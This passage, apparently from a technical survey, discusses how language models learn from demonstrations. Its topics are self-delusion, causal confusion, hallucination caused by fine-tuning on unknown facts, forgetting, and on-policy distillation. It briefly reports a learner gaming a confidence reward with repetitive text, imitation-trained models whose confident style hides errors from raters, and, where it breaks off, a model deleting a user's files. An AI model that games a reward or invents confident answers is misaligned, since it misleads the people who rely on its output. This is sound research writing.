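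Next-token training teaches a model only to condition on earlier response tokens, because the demonstrator wrote all of those tokens in the training data. Labelling the turns of a conversation doesn't solve this, since the demonstrator also wrote the turns labelled as the assistant's. Ortega and colleagues call the resulting error self-delusion.

Conditioning on its own tokens also lets a learner match the text. After writing A, a copy of the AA/BB demonstrator must continue as if the demonstrator had written that A. This does no harm if only the text matters. But if A means that a coin landed heads, the learner's later statements will be as confident as those of someone who saw the coin, and when asked whether it is sure, it will say yes as often as the demonstrator did.

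The hidden fact also affects the environment's responses, so the environment's probabilities no longer cancel as they did for tool results. After opening box 1, the expert always finds a prize, but the learner finds one only half the time. So even a learner that matches the expert's choices exactly produces trajectories with a forward KL of 0.69 from the expert's.

Ortega and colleagues also simulated a choice between five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert knows which is best and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. The learner starts by giving each machine a 20% chance of being the best. The next table shows the chance it should then give that the machine it just played is the best, under each way of treating its own action.

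| Treatment of the learner's own action | After a loss | After a win |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | 33% | 82% |
| Intervention | 8% | 43% |

Under conditioning, a loss makes the machine look better, because the learner treats having chosen it as evidence that it is good, and this outweighs the evidence from losing. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 plays for each treatment. Two of the three runs with conditioning settled mostly on a wrong machine, while all three with intervention ended mostly on the best one. These few runs only illustrate the problem, but the table follows directly from the probabilities.

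More demonstrations do not remove this error, even if they include every possible sequence of actions and results, because the hidden fact influenced every demonstrated action. Ortega and colleagues propose letting the learner act during training while an expert who knows the hidden fact supplies the action they would have taken. This resembles DAgger, which was designed for unfamiliar states and becomes less useful as the learner gets better at predicting the expert. With hidden information, the expert's corrections remain necessary even when the learner predicts the expert well. The error is small when the rest of the context reveals the hidden fact, as when a user states clearly what they want.

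### Causal confusion

A learner can also go wrong even when it sees everything the demonstrator sees. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan and colleagues, 2019) identified this problem in robotics and control. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) explains that the learner observes all the inputs but has no information about which of them caused the expert's actions. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot learning to make coffee from demonstrations in which the cup always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to locate the cup from the bowl's position. It then grasps the cup in every training scene, but may miss it when someone moves the bowl.

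A rule based on the cup and a rule based on the bowl have the same loss on these demonstrations, because both match the demonstrator's distribution in the situations the demonstrator met. The equivalence with trajectory matching therefore holds, but it doesn't determine what the learner does when the cup and the bowl are apart.

A common misleading cue is the previous action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls reliance on this cue the copycat problem. Suppose a driver switches between accelerating and braking at 5% of steps, always in response to the traffic. A learner that repeats the last action predicts 95% of the driver's actions correctly, but once it has stopped it never starts again. If the learner instead assigns a 5% probability to switching at every step, its loss is 0.20 nats per step, compared with 0.69 for giving both actions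 equal probability and zero for reading the traffic perfectly. Reaching the minimum loss still requires reading the traffic, but the simpler rule already achieves most of the possible reduction.

To remedy causal confusion, de Haan and colleagues propose learning policies that rely on different sets of inputs, then intervening in the environment to find the right one. Intervening can separate inputs that always occur together in the demonstrations. De Haan and colleagues saw signs of causal confusion in natural imitation problems, but tested their remedy only in simpler, synthetic ones.

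### Facts the model does not know

In a 2023 talk covered by The Decoder, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued that fine-tuning can teach a model to invent facts. He pictured a pretrained model as containing a graph of facts, which fine-tuning teaches it to use. If the model already knows that Star Wars is science fiction, a demonstration giving that answer teaches it to report what it knows. But if it has never learned that the film about Han Solo is called *Solo*, a demonstration with the correct title teaches it to answer without knowing. Demonstrations can also teach a model to withhold what it knows. Goldberg (2023) adds in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that a model trained on another model's answers may learn to say "I don't know" to questions it could have answered, because the other model didn't know the answers.

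Goldberg's argument applies only to questions the model must answer from memory, and he expects supervised training to work well for tasks based on a supplied text. A reader of his essay objected that in OpenAI's evaluation of InstructGPT, supervised fine-tuning reduced invented content compared with the original model. However, that evaluation concerned tasks such as summarising a supplied text, where the demonstrator and learner see the same information.

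Unlike the coin, a factual question has the same answer every time, so the learner could memorise it. But memorising one film title doesn't help with a question about another film. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that the learner falls back on a blind guess, the single distribution of answers that gives the lowest loss over all the unfamiliar training examples, much as an even split between heads and tails does for the coin.

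They tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In one dataset, the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, while the answers to unfamiliar ones were always B or C. As test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions moved towards an even split between B and C. In another experiment, they replaced the answers to unfamiliar trivia questions with "I don't know", and the model gave that reply more often as test questions became less familiar. When they gave the same number of "I don't know" labels to randomly chosen questions, the model gave the reply equally often for familiar and unfamiliar questions. The reply was therefore useful only when the demonstrations linked it to the limits of the model's knowledge.

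### The effect of learning new facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested whether fine-tuning a model on correct facts it doesn't know makes it less accurate on other questions. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question with ten different sets of examples in the prompt, and each time collected the most likely answer and 16 sampled answers. They classed a fact as unknown if none of these answers was right. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different proportions of unknown facts, and tested it on questions that were not in the training data.

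| Facts in the training data | Test accuracy, best stopping point | Test accuracy, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Most-likely answer always right | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| Most-likely answer sometimes right | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| Right only among sampled answers | 39.2% | 35.4% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% |
| Natural mixture, 36% unknown | 43.5% | 41.8% |

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. At the best stopping point, usually after five to ten epochs, it had learned few of them, and removing them from the data made almost no difference. The unknown facts did harm when training continued until the model had memorised them. After 50 epochs on unknown facts alone, it answered only 55.8% of the questions it had always got right before.

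Across the mixtures of known and unknown facts, a simple formula predicted test accuracy well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share known and learned) − 8.3 × (share unknown and learned)

Both shares are fractions of the whole training set. For a dataset that is half unknown, the formula implies that learning all the unknown facts lowers accuracy by about 4.2 percentage points. Measured accuracy also fell by 4.2 points, from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% at 50 epochs. There was a smaller effect on kinds of question that were absent from the training data.

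Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the unknown answers in this half-unknown dataset with "I don't know". At the best stopping point, the model answered 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Right answers fell from 43% to 36% of all questions, but wrong answers fell from 57% to 22%. The new labels also prevented most of the damage from longer training.

The experiment used one model and short factual answers, but Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in general instruction data in *Stick to What You Know*. They split demonstrations into individual claims and asked the Qwen3-4B base model several questions about each one. They removed the claims it could not consistently recall, and replaced the whole response with a refusal if too little remained. They then trained one model on the edited demonstrations and another on the originals, and asked each for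 biographies of 500 people.

The share of claims that a fact-checker could support rose from 36.0% to 56.2%, but the number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561 and refusals rose from 4 to 252. The number of unsupported claims fell further, from about 9,000 to 2,000. Training on the base model's own answers instead did not help, probably because those answers contained false claims.

Becker and colleagues also varied the share of known claims while keeping the prompts and the 302 refusals in the training data fixed. In the biographies, 51.8% of claims were supported when all the factual claims in training were known, compared with 39.5% when half were known and 39.1% when none were, so the effect was not linear here. The models' refusals fell from 214 to 13 and then to 4. This fits Kang and colleagues' result with random labels, because refusals are a less reliable sign of missing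 knowledge when other demonstrations assert things the model doesn't know. The comparison is imperfect because responses with fewer known claims were also shorter.

### Guessing or forgetting

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the loss of accuracy in Qwen and Llama models but explained it differently. They argue that new facts mainly interfere with the model's memory of similar old ones. When they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on equal numbers of known and unknown facts, its accuracy on other facts it had known well peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points. This drop did not occur when they fine-tuned it only on known facts.

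To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model that invented locations were in real countries. Some locations had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", while others had random identifiers. The model learned both kinds completely. Its accuracy on real locations fell by 39 points after a million facts with realistic names, but by no more than 4 with identifiers. At 10,000 facts, making the names less realistic in steps reduced the fall from 10.3 points to 7.2, 3.8 and then 2.1. They argue that if the model were just learning to answer without knowing, both kinds of name should do similar harm.

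The experiment is good evidence of interference, but weaker evidence against Schulman's account. A model can easily tell an identifier from a city, so it could learn to guess about identifiers without changing how it answers questions about real places. Kaplan and colleagues also count only errors on questions the model answered correctly before, whereas Schulman's argument is mainly about questions it could never answer. Becker and colleagues' refusal counts suggest that fine-tuning changes behaviour on those questions too, so both effects may occur. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that the answers to newly learned facts become more likely even in unrelated contexts, which would fit either account.

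The distinction matters for choosing a remedy. Kaplan and colleagues kept a frozen copy of the model after one epoch on known facts, then penalised departures from the copy's predictions during later training. This reduced the loss of old facts from about 15 points to 2, while the model still learned nearly all the new ones. The method protects existing knowledge, but it doesn't train the model to say when it lacks an answer. That requires demonstrations or rewards that depend on which answers the model has already learned.

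Invented facts can come from pretraining as well as fine-tuning. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on work with Adam Kalai of OpenAI, presents a proof that pretraining encourages them and recommends that later training penalise errors more than "I don't know".

### Gaps in ability

Missing ability is harder to define than missing information. A small model may have all the information needed to solve a problem but be unable to do the calculation. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues studied this when many developers were training small open models on ChatGPT's output. They fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of mostly public ChatGPT conversations.

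Paid raters judged about 70% of the best model's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But the fine-tuned models did no better than their base models on tests of general knowledge, factual questions and programming, and sometimes did worse. They had learned to write confident, well-organised answers like ChatGPT's without becoming more accurate, and raters without specialist knowledge often missed the errors. Using a larger base model helped much more than training on more conversations.

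A narrower experiment in the same paper gave a very different result. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers in the style of one factual benchmark. Training a model on these substantially improved its accuracy on the benchmark, almost to ChatGPT's level. Six thousand examples can't have supplied most of the facts in the test, so the model probably learned to make better use of facts it already had. Gekhman and colleagues reach the same conclusion about fine-tuning on known facts.

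Later work on reasoning showed that learners can gain much more from strong demonstrators than the paper's title suggests. In Li, Cao and colleagues' experiment, training on the worked solutions made a 32-billion-parameter model considerably more accurate in mathematics. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) describes training on strong models' long reasoning as the main way to build small reasoning models.

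One reason may be that written reasoning turns a difficult step into several easier ones. Suppose a small model gets a four-step calculation right 30% of the time when it has to give the result at once, but gets each step right 99% of the time when it writes them all out. Training it on demonstrations that show only the result teaches it to attempt something it can't do reliably. If the demonstrations show every step, the teacher's intermediate results are in the text for the model to use, and it learns a procedure that works 96% of the time.

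Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, found that models with up to three billion parameters did not consistently gain from training on long reasoning or on solutions from larger teachers. Mixing long and short solutions, or solutions from larger and smaller teachers, worked better than either kind alone. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* cites similar findings, including that even a little long reasoning data can sharply reduce a small model's performance.

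Such failures don't always mean the model lacks the necessary ability. In Kopiczko and colleagues' experiments, a model that left most of its answers unfinished after one epoch finished nearly all of them after repeated training on a smaller set. A model trained too briefly can therefore look incapable of learning from its teacher. The teacher's style can also hinder learning, which may be why Chandra and colleagues got better results from human solutions after a related model had paraphrased them. To isolate a gap in ability, researchers would need to compare teachers whose solutions are similar in length and style, and train each student until its results stop improving.

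## Training on the learner's own responses instead

Ordinary fine-tuning does not train a learner to continue its own text. On-policy distillation and reinforcement learning do, and many researchers argue that such training makes models forget less and generalise better. However, most of the evidence comes from comparisons that change several factors at once. When researchers changed these factors separately, the source of the training responses mattered less than expected for most outcomes.

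### How on-policy distillation works

In each training step, the learner generates a complete response to a prompt. The teacher then computes its own next-token probabilities at every position in that response, and training moves the learner's probabilities closer to the teacher's. The updated learner generates the next batch of responses.

Suppose the learner writes AB, but the teacher nearly always repeats its first token. The teacher gives B a low probability after A, which shows that B was a poor choice. If the response has a third token, the teacher's probabilities also show what should follow AB. Demonstrations from the AA/BB demonstrator would never contain that prefix.

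The usual measure at each position is the reverse KL, and *OPRD* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to compute it. The exact calculation uses the whole vocabulary, which for Qwen3 means about 151,000 probabilities at every position. A second method needs less computation because it uses only the tokens the learner ranks highest, typically between 4 and 64, but it ignores any token to which the teacher gives a high probability and the learner a low one. The most common method uses only the token the learner generated and needs the least computation.

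With p for the teacher and q for the learner, the average of log q(v) − log p(v) over tokens v drawn from the learner is the reverse KL. But training can't simply differentiate this quantity for a sampled token. The teacher's term doesn't depend on the learner's parameters, and the gradient of the learner's term averages to zero:

Σ q(v) ∇ log q(v) = Σ ∇ q(v) = ∇ 1 = 0

Developers therefore use log p(v) − log q(v) as a reward. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the learner gives it 0.1, the reward is 1.61 and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.01 and the learner gives it 0.4, the reward is −3.69. Lambert notes that this reward fits easily into reinforcement learning software and provides feedback on every token, whereas a correctness check provides one score per response.

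The method requires access to the teacher's probabilities and usually a tokenizer shared by the teacher and learner. Lambert also describes a variant in which the teacher is the same model with extra information in its prompt. The company Cursor used this variant to train its coding model Composer 2.5, inserting hints where the model had made a common mistake. Such a teacher has information the learner lacks, as in the hidden coin example. The hint does little harm if the learner could have worked it out from the code, but otherwise it trains the learner to guess.

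### Prefixes and direction are separate choices

Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) point out in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* that a developer with the teacher's full probabilities can use either the forward or the reverse KL with either the teacher's or the learner's prefixes. Papers often treat the two choices as linked, pairing the teacher's prefixes with the forward KL and the learner's prefixes with the reverse KL.

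To illustrate the difference, suppose a teacher starts with A or B equally often and repeats its first token 98% of the time. The learner starts with A 80% of the time, repeats A 90% of the time, and repeats B 60% of the time. The next table shows the sum of the token divergences under each combination.

| Prefixes written by | Direction at each token | Total | Equals a KL between whole responses? |
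|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Forward | 0.46 | Yes, the forward KL |
| Learner | Forward | 0.35 | No |
| Teacher | Reverse | 0.69 | No |
| Learner | Reverse | 0.44 | Yes, the reverse KL |

The learner does worst after B. The totals are higher on the teacher's prefixes because half of them begin with B, compared with a fifth of the learner's. All four totals are zero if the learner copies the teacher exactly. DAgger with a logarithmic loss resembles combining the learner's prefixes with the forward KL, so a useful method needn't correspond to a KL between whole responses.

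Even when training uses the learner's prefixes and the reverse KL, common implementations don't follow the full gradient of the KL between responses. Changing the learner's first-token probabilities changes both the mismatch at that token and how often each prefix occurs at the next token. These implementations treat the sampled response as fixed, so they ignore the effect on later prefixes.

In the example, the reverse KL at the second token is 0.08 after A and 0.90 after B. If the learner's second-token probabilities stayed fixed, the reverse KL between whole responses would be lowest when the learner started with A about 69% of the time, because it would then produce B, the prefix it handles badly, less often. The standard update still moves the probability of A towards 50%. Once the learner has corrected its behaviour after both prefixes, the reverse KL between whole responses is also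 lowest at 50%.

If the learner can't correct that behaviour, the missing part of the gradient can change the outcome. For the earlier learner that can't see its first token, the reverse KL between responses favours writing either AA about 95% of the time or BB about 95% of the time with this teacher. The standard update instead moves the first token to an even split between A and B, which makes an even split best for the second token too. Half the learner's responses are then AB or BA, as they would be under the forward KL. Calling on-policy distillation mode-seeking because it uses the reverse KL can therefore be misleading.

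### The case that on-policy training forgets less

Fine-tuning on a new task often damages abilities the model already had. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared this damage under supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For reinforcement learning, the reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. Because training settings affect how much a model learns and forgets, they trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved. Both methods improved the new task, but reinforcement learning caused almost no loss of earlier abilities, while supervised fine-tuning damaged them, most severely when the new task was mathematics.

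They looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under either method, using a small network that they could train to convergence many times. The new task was to label images of handwritten digits, with any even number accepted for an even digit and any odd number for an odd one. They measured forgetting on images of clothing, which the network had also learned to classify. The best predictor was the KL from the original network to the fine-tuned one, measured only on the new task. A quadratic curve in this KL accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34–58% for measures of how far the weights had moved. In the language models, the KL accounted for 71%.

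Many different labelings were correct in the digit task, so Shenfeld and colleagues could also calculate which fully correct one was closest to the original network. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Fine-tuning on the output of a network trained by reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting. In these experiments, forgetting depended on how far the training data lay from the original model, and using fixed data did no harm by itself.

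Reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the original model, for reasons a small example can illustrate. Suppose the original model writes AA 45% of the time, BB 5% of the time and wrong answers otherwise, and both AA and BB count as correct. Keeping only its correct responses gives 90% AA and 10% BB. The resulting KL(new || original) is 0.69, the lowest possible for a fully correct distribution. Copying a demonstrator who always writes BB also gives fully correct responses, but the KL is 3.0.

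Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the closest correct policy in this sense. Their proof uses the KL with the new policy first, whereas the best predictor of forgetting is the KL with the original policy first. In the digit task, the KL used in the proof predicted forgetting nearly as well, accounting for 93% of the variation.

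A further experiment tested whether the advantage came from learning from wrong answers, which supervised fine-tuning never uses. On the science questions, a method that sampled from the learner and trained only on its correct answers behaved like full reinforcement learning. A method that used fixed examples of right and wrong answers behaved like supervised fine-tuning. This suggests that the advantage comes from training on the learner's own responses rather than from using wrong answers.

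Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same overall pattern with Llama and Qwen models of up to eight billion parameters. They trained the models on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, then tested them on the other tasks, as well as on mathematics and safety. Supervised fine-tuning caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning, whether the demonstrations came from a larger model or were the original model's own responses, filtered for correctness. Collecting new responses from the learner at the start of each epoch removed much of the forgetting and was more efficient than collecting them at every step.

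### A simulation with one mode or two

Chen and colleagues tried to explain why supervised fine-tuning forgets more than reinforcement learning, even though the forward KL is mass-covering. They used one-dimensional bell curves to compare the forward KL, which represented supervised fine-tuning, with the reverse KL, which represented reinforcement learning. One peak represented old knowledge and another the new task, and they measured how much of each peak the learner still overlapped.

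When the learner was a single bell curve, it did forget less under the forward KL. By the time its overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9, its overlap with the old one had fallen by 0.64 under the forward KL and by 0.70 under the reverse KL. A single curve has to move or stretch to reach the new peak, and stretching keeps more of it over the old one.

The result reversed when the learner had two curves and could adjust the share of probability in each. For the same gain, the learner trained with the forward KL lost 0.12 of the old overlap, while the one trained with the reverse KL moved its spare curve to the new peak and left the old one largely intact. Chen and colleagues argue that a pretrained model is more like this two-curve learner because it already has many modes.

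In these simulations, the forward-KL learner trained only on samples from the new peak. A mass-covering objective preserves only what the target distribution contains, and fine-tuning data for one task usually contains no examples of other tasks. This explains much of the apparent paradox without assuming any special property of language models.

The simulation is also only a loose analogy for forgetting in a language model. Both peaks in the simulation belong to one probability distribution, so adding probability to one can require taking it from the other. In a language model, old and new tasks mostly have different prompts, and the probabilities after each prompt sum to one separately. When the prompts differ, forgetting has to come from the parameters they share, which the simulation leaves out.

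### Changing one thing at a time

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning differ in the source of the responses, the training objective, and the amount of feedback per response. Distillation allows a cleaner comparison. Piskorz and colleagues distilled eight-billion-parameter teachers into one-billion-parameter Llama models, varying the prefixes, the direction of the KL divergence and the learning rate independently. The tasks were medical questions, science questions and Countdown puzzles with three numbers. They first trained a separate teacher on each task so that the student had something to learn from it, and ran every configuration with three random seeds.

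The source of the prefixes made almost no difference to the best average accuracy over the three tasks, which was 72% on-policy and 73% off-policy. The direction of the KL divergence mattered more. With the forward KL, average accuracy stayed between 71% and 73% for both sets of prefixes and both learning rates, while with the reverse KL it ranged from 35% to 72%. One of the most extreme cases occurred on the medical questions.

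| Prefixes written by | Direction | Accuracy, learning rate 0.00001 | Accuracy, learning rate 0.00005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | Forward | 67.0% | 55.7% |
| Teacher | Forward | 68.2% | 62.8% |
| Learner | Reverse | 69.3% | 59.3% |
| Teacher | Reverse | 5.7% | 46.0% |

The 5.7% accuracy varied greatly between seeds and depended on the teacher's sampling temperature. Piskorz and colleagues normally sampled the teacher at temperature 0.5. When they increased the temperature to 1 without changing the loss, accuracy rose to 27.0%.

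Forgetting depended mainly on the learning rate. At the lower rate, the average score on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. At the higher rate, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, and on-policy training did not consistently reduce the drop. The learning rate also determined how many weights stayed nearly unchanged, which other researchers had attributed to on-policy training. About 85–90% of weights stayed nearly unchanged at the lower rate, compared with 52–60% at the higher one.

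These patterns also appeared with Qwen models and in runs that estimated the divergence from one sampled token instead of the whole vocabulary.

### What the gradients explain

The gradient of each divergence helps to explain why prefixes matter more under the reverse KL. At a given prefix, the derivative with respect to the learner's logit for token v is

forward KL: q(v) − p(v)

reverse KL: q(v) × [log(q(v)/p(v)) − KL(q ‖ p)]

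A training step moves the logit in the opposite direction. The next table shows the change from a step of size 1 when there are only two possible tokens.

| Learner's probability for the token | Teacher's probability for it | Change under the forward KL | Change under the reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.5 | +0.50 | +0.007 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | −0.50 | −1.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.000001 | −0.50 | −3.5 |

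Under the forward KL, the change is never more than 1 in size. Under the reverse KL, a token to which the learner gives very little probability gains almost nothing, as BB did in the earlier example. But the change has no upper limit when the learner uses a token to which the teacher gives almost no probability. The reverse KL therefore works mainly by suppressing the learner's own mistakes, which occur most often on the learner's own prefixes.

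Piskorz and colleagues prove a related result about single updates. If two sources produce similar distributions of responses, the average forward-KL updates from those sources are also similar, provided that the learner's logits don't change too sharply with its parameters. The reverse KL has no such guarantee, because even a rare prefix can contribute an enormous gradient. The researchers acknowledge that their result doesn't prove that two complete training runs will end with similar models.

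To test the idea over a range of prefixes, they blended the learner's and teacher's token probabilities in different proportions and trained on text sampled from the blends. On Countdown, accuracy with the forward KL stayed above 80% for every blend. With the reverse KL at the lower learning rate, accuracy was much higher when the text was closer to the learner's. Without a limit on the size of each gradient, performance deteriorated substantially under the reverse KL, while the forward KL remained effective.

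Training with the forward KL on the learner's prefixes did not always go smoothly, even when final accuracy was stable. In some science and medical runs, the learner's responses became largely incoherent early in training, and the teacher's predictions on them were nearly uniform over the vocabulary. The divergence was low because the learner's predictions were equally uncertain. The responses then became coherent again from the start onwards, because better early tokens gave the teacher better prefixes to predict from.

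When Piskorz and colleagues instructed a teacher to reason in Spanish, learners adopted Spanish almost completely in every configuration except the one that used the reverse KL on the learner's own prefixes. This is probably because the teacher still gives English a reasonable probability after an English prefix, so the learner can keep the reverse KL low without switching. On-policy training with this loss may therefore help a model acquire a teacher's ability without its incidental habits.

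### Whether the studies conflict

The distillation experiments and the studies of forgetting changed different things, which may explain why their results appear to conflict. In Piskorz and colleagues' main comparison, every configuration had the same teacher as its target. In the comparisons of supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, the two methods also had different targets. Reinforcement learning shifted the original model's own probabilities towards correct responses, while the demonstrations often came from another model. Shenfeld and colleagues reversed the result by changing only the target, using the closest correct labels.

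The learning rate may explain another part of the difference. Chen and colleagues' default rate for supervised fine-tuning was 0.0001, twice the rate at which Piskorz and colleagues saw severe forgetting under both sources of prefixes. Lowering it to 0.00001 reduced forgetting, but the model failed to reach the same accuracy on the new task, even after more epochs. In distillation with the forward KL, the low rate was enough to learn the new task and also limited forgetting. A dedicated teacher may have made the new task easier to learn without large updates.

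The learning rate is a less convincing explanation for Shenfeld and colleagues' results, because they compared the best trade-offs over many settings. But their own account, based on the target, doesn't easily explain why Chen and colleagues saw forgetting after fine-tuning on the original model's own correct responses. Those responses are the closest correct target when data is unlimited, but in two epochs of training on a finite set, the learner can move towards the sampled responses and away from the distribution that produced them.

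The findings are compatible if forgetting depends on how far a model moves from its starting point, and if both the target and the learning rate affect that distance. Measuring the KL from the original model in the distillation runs would test this. If on-policy and off-policy learners with equal KL forgot equally, the source of the prefixes would affect forgetting only by changing how far the model moves.

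### Harder tasks and changed rules

A separate claim is that reinforcement learning teaches general rules while supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to memorise. The best-known evidence, reported by Lambert, is an experiment called *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu et al., 2025). One task asked a model to make 24 from four playing cards. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in testing. Another task asked it to follow directions through city streets, using absolute directions such as north in training and left and right in testing. In the text version of the street task, reinforcement learning raised accuracy per step under the changed rule from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 1.3%.

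We would expect this collapse if the learner had stopped using the rule. Every demonstration used absolute directions, so always answering with them fitted the data as well as following the instructions did. Both policies would also earn the same reward for correct answers under the old rule. But the original model already followed the changed rule fairly well, and a method that keeps the model close to the original is more likely to preserve that ability. The result could therefore be due to less forgetting as much as to better learning of rules.

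Piskorz and colleagues object that such comparisons leave the role of on-policy data unclear because they also change the objective and the amount of feedback. Their experiment nevertheless supports part of the claim. They took models trained on Countdown puzzles with three numbers and tested them on puzzles with four, without further training. At the lower learning rate, models trained on text closer to their own output scored about 10–15% higher under both directions of the KL divergence. The teacher was the same in every case, so the benefit came from the prefixes.

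The advantage didn't reliably last when Piskorz and colleagues then trained the models by reinforcement learning on the four-number puzzles. Some off-policy models that began near zero ended with the highest rewards, and several models trained with the reverse KL at the lower learning rate improved quickly and then collapsed. The models trained with the forward KL also solved more of the original three-number puzzles when given ten attempts, even where their accuracy on one attempt was similar. A model's first score on a harder task was therefore a poor predictor of how well it could perform after further training.

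### A teacher on unfamiliar prefixes

On-policy distillation should help most with long responses, because the learner has more chances to drift from what the teacher would write. The teachers' responses in the main distillation experiments averaged only 94–135 tokens. In a mathematics experiment where they averaged 622 tokens, on-policy training with the reverse KL reached the highest score. Piskorz and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so they treat this result as suggestive.

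Long responses are also harder for the teacher, which has to give feedback on text it would be unlikely to write itself. In *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026) had a 1.5-billion-parameter model begin solutions to competition problems and a 32-billion-parameter teacher finish them. The longer the learner's part was, the less often the teacher reached the right answer and the less confident it was about the next token. The teacher remained more confident when continuing its own text.

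Accuracy may have fallen because the teacher's guidance is worse on unfamiliar text, or because the learner had already made a mistake that even good guidance couldn't repair. Lower confidence doesn't prove that the guidance is bad, because a teacher should spread its probability across continuations when several are reasonable. Researchers could separate the two causes by having an independent solver finish the same partial solutions, or by comparing error-free prefixes of equal length.

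Liu and colleagues also varied the maximum length of the responses used in training. Their small learner's average score over three years of the AIME mathematics competition was 36.4% with a limit of 3,000 tokens, 37.2% with 9,000, 37.4% with 16,000 and 35.1% with 39,000. The score levelled off and then fell as the limit increased, though the differences are small for a test of 90 problems.

If the teacher gives every token the same probability, the reverse KL is lowest when the learner does too, so following its gradient makes the learner less certain. This differs from their argument that an uncertain teacher leaves the learner to reinforce its own habits. Training is still harmful if the learner was right to be certain, but the harm comes from copying the teacher's uncertainty.

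Their remedy adds a reward for choosing tokens after which the teacher is more confident. It compares the learner's eight most likely tokens at positions where the learner is uncertain. With a limit of 39,000 tokens, the reward raised the average on the three competitions from 35.1% to 39.3%, but with a limit of 3,000, the average fell from 36.4% to 33.9%. The benefit at long lengths supports their diagnosis. However, the teacher's confidence is an imperfect guide. When they gave this reward ten times its usual weight, the learner produced repetitive text that made the teacher confident without solving the problem.

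### Why sampling can help without new information

In distillation, the teacher's probabilities on a new prefix provide information that the demonstrations didn't contain. It is harder to explain why on-policy training helps when the feedback comes from a model trained on the same fixed data as the learner. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025), Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues study this problem for human preferences, where the data are pairs of responses labeled with the one people preferred.

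An offline method trains the learner directly on these pairs. An online method first trains a reward model to predict the preferences, then uses it to judge responses the learner writes. The reward model can't contain more information about human preferences than the pairs it trained on, and sampling from the learner adds none. Swamy and colleagues prove that both methods produce the same result if the reward models and learners can represent equivalent sets of functions and training finds the optimum.

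A similar result holds for demonstrations. A method called SPIN treats each demonstration as a good response and the learner's own response as a bad one. In its simplest form, SPIN has the same average gradient as ordinary fine-tuning. Its extra term is the gradient of the learner's log-probability, averaged over the learner's own responses. This average is zero for the same reason as in the calculation for a sampled token.

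In practice, the online method performed better when Swamy and colleagues trained models to summarise text, using the same data, starting model and optimiser for both methods. For the online method, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt and used the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest as a new preference pair. Even a model already trained on all the human preferences improved after a further round of online training, without any new human data.

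Nearly tripling the training set by adding prompts barely changed the result, which is evidence against the explanation that extra samples simply made the optimisation easier. A further online round still helped when all the summaries came from one model, so the advantage does not seem to come from training reward models on more varied data.

Their preferred explanation is that judging a response can be simpler than writing one. You can judge a route through a maze by checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to produce such routes from any starting point, you need to know which way to turn at every junction. A reward model may therefore learn a simple rule from relatively few comparisons. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that do well under simple rules, instead of every policy the learner could represent.

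The equivalence theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns the best fit to the data, not how easily training finds a rule that holds for new responses. As supporting evidence, Swamy and colleagues found that reward models much smaller than the learner were almost as good at picking the best of several summaries. They also found that reward models that had to build their score from token probabilities, as a learner does, predicted held-out preferences less accurately than those that scored the whole response.

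## New prompts and rare actions

A learner can match its demonstrator closely on the training prompts and still do things the demonstrator would never do. It may do them occasionally even on those prompts, because a small forward KL does not rule out rare mistakes. It may do them often on other prompts, because the training objective does not cover them.

### How often a learner can do what its demonstrator never does

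Suppose the demonstrator never takes some action, such as deleting a user's files, and the learner takes it in a share s of its responses. The learner then gives a total probability of 1 − s to responses without the action, and the demonstrator gives them a probability of 1. Merging responses into groups can't increase the forward KL, so sorting them only by whether they contain the action gives a lower limit on D, the forward KL between whole responses:

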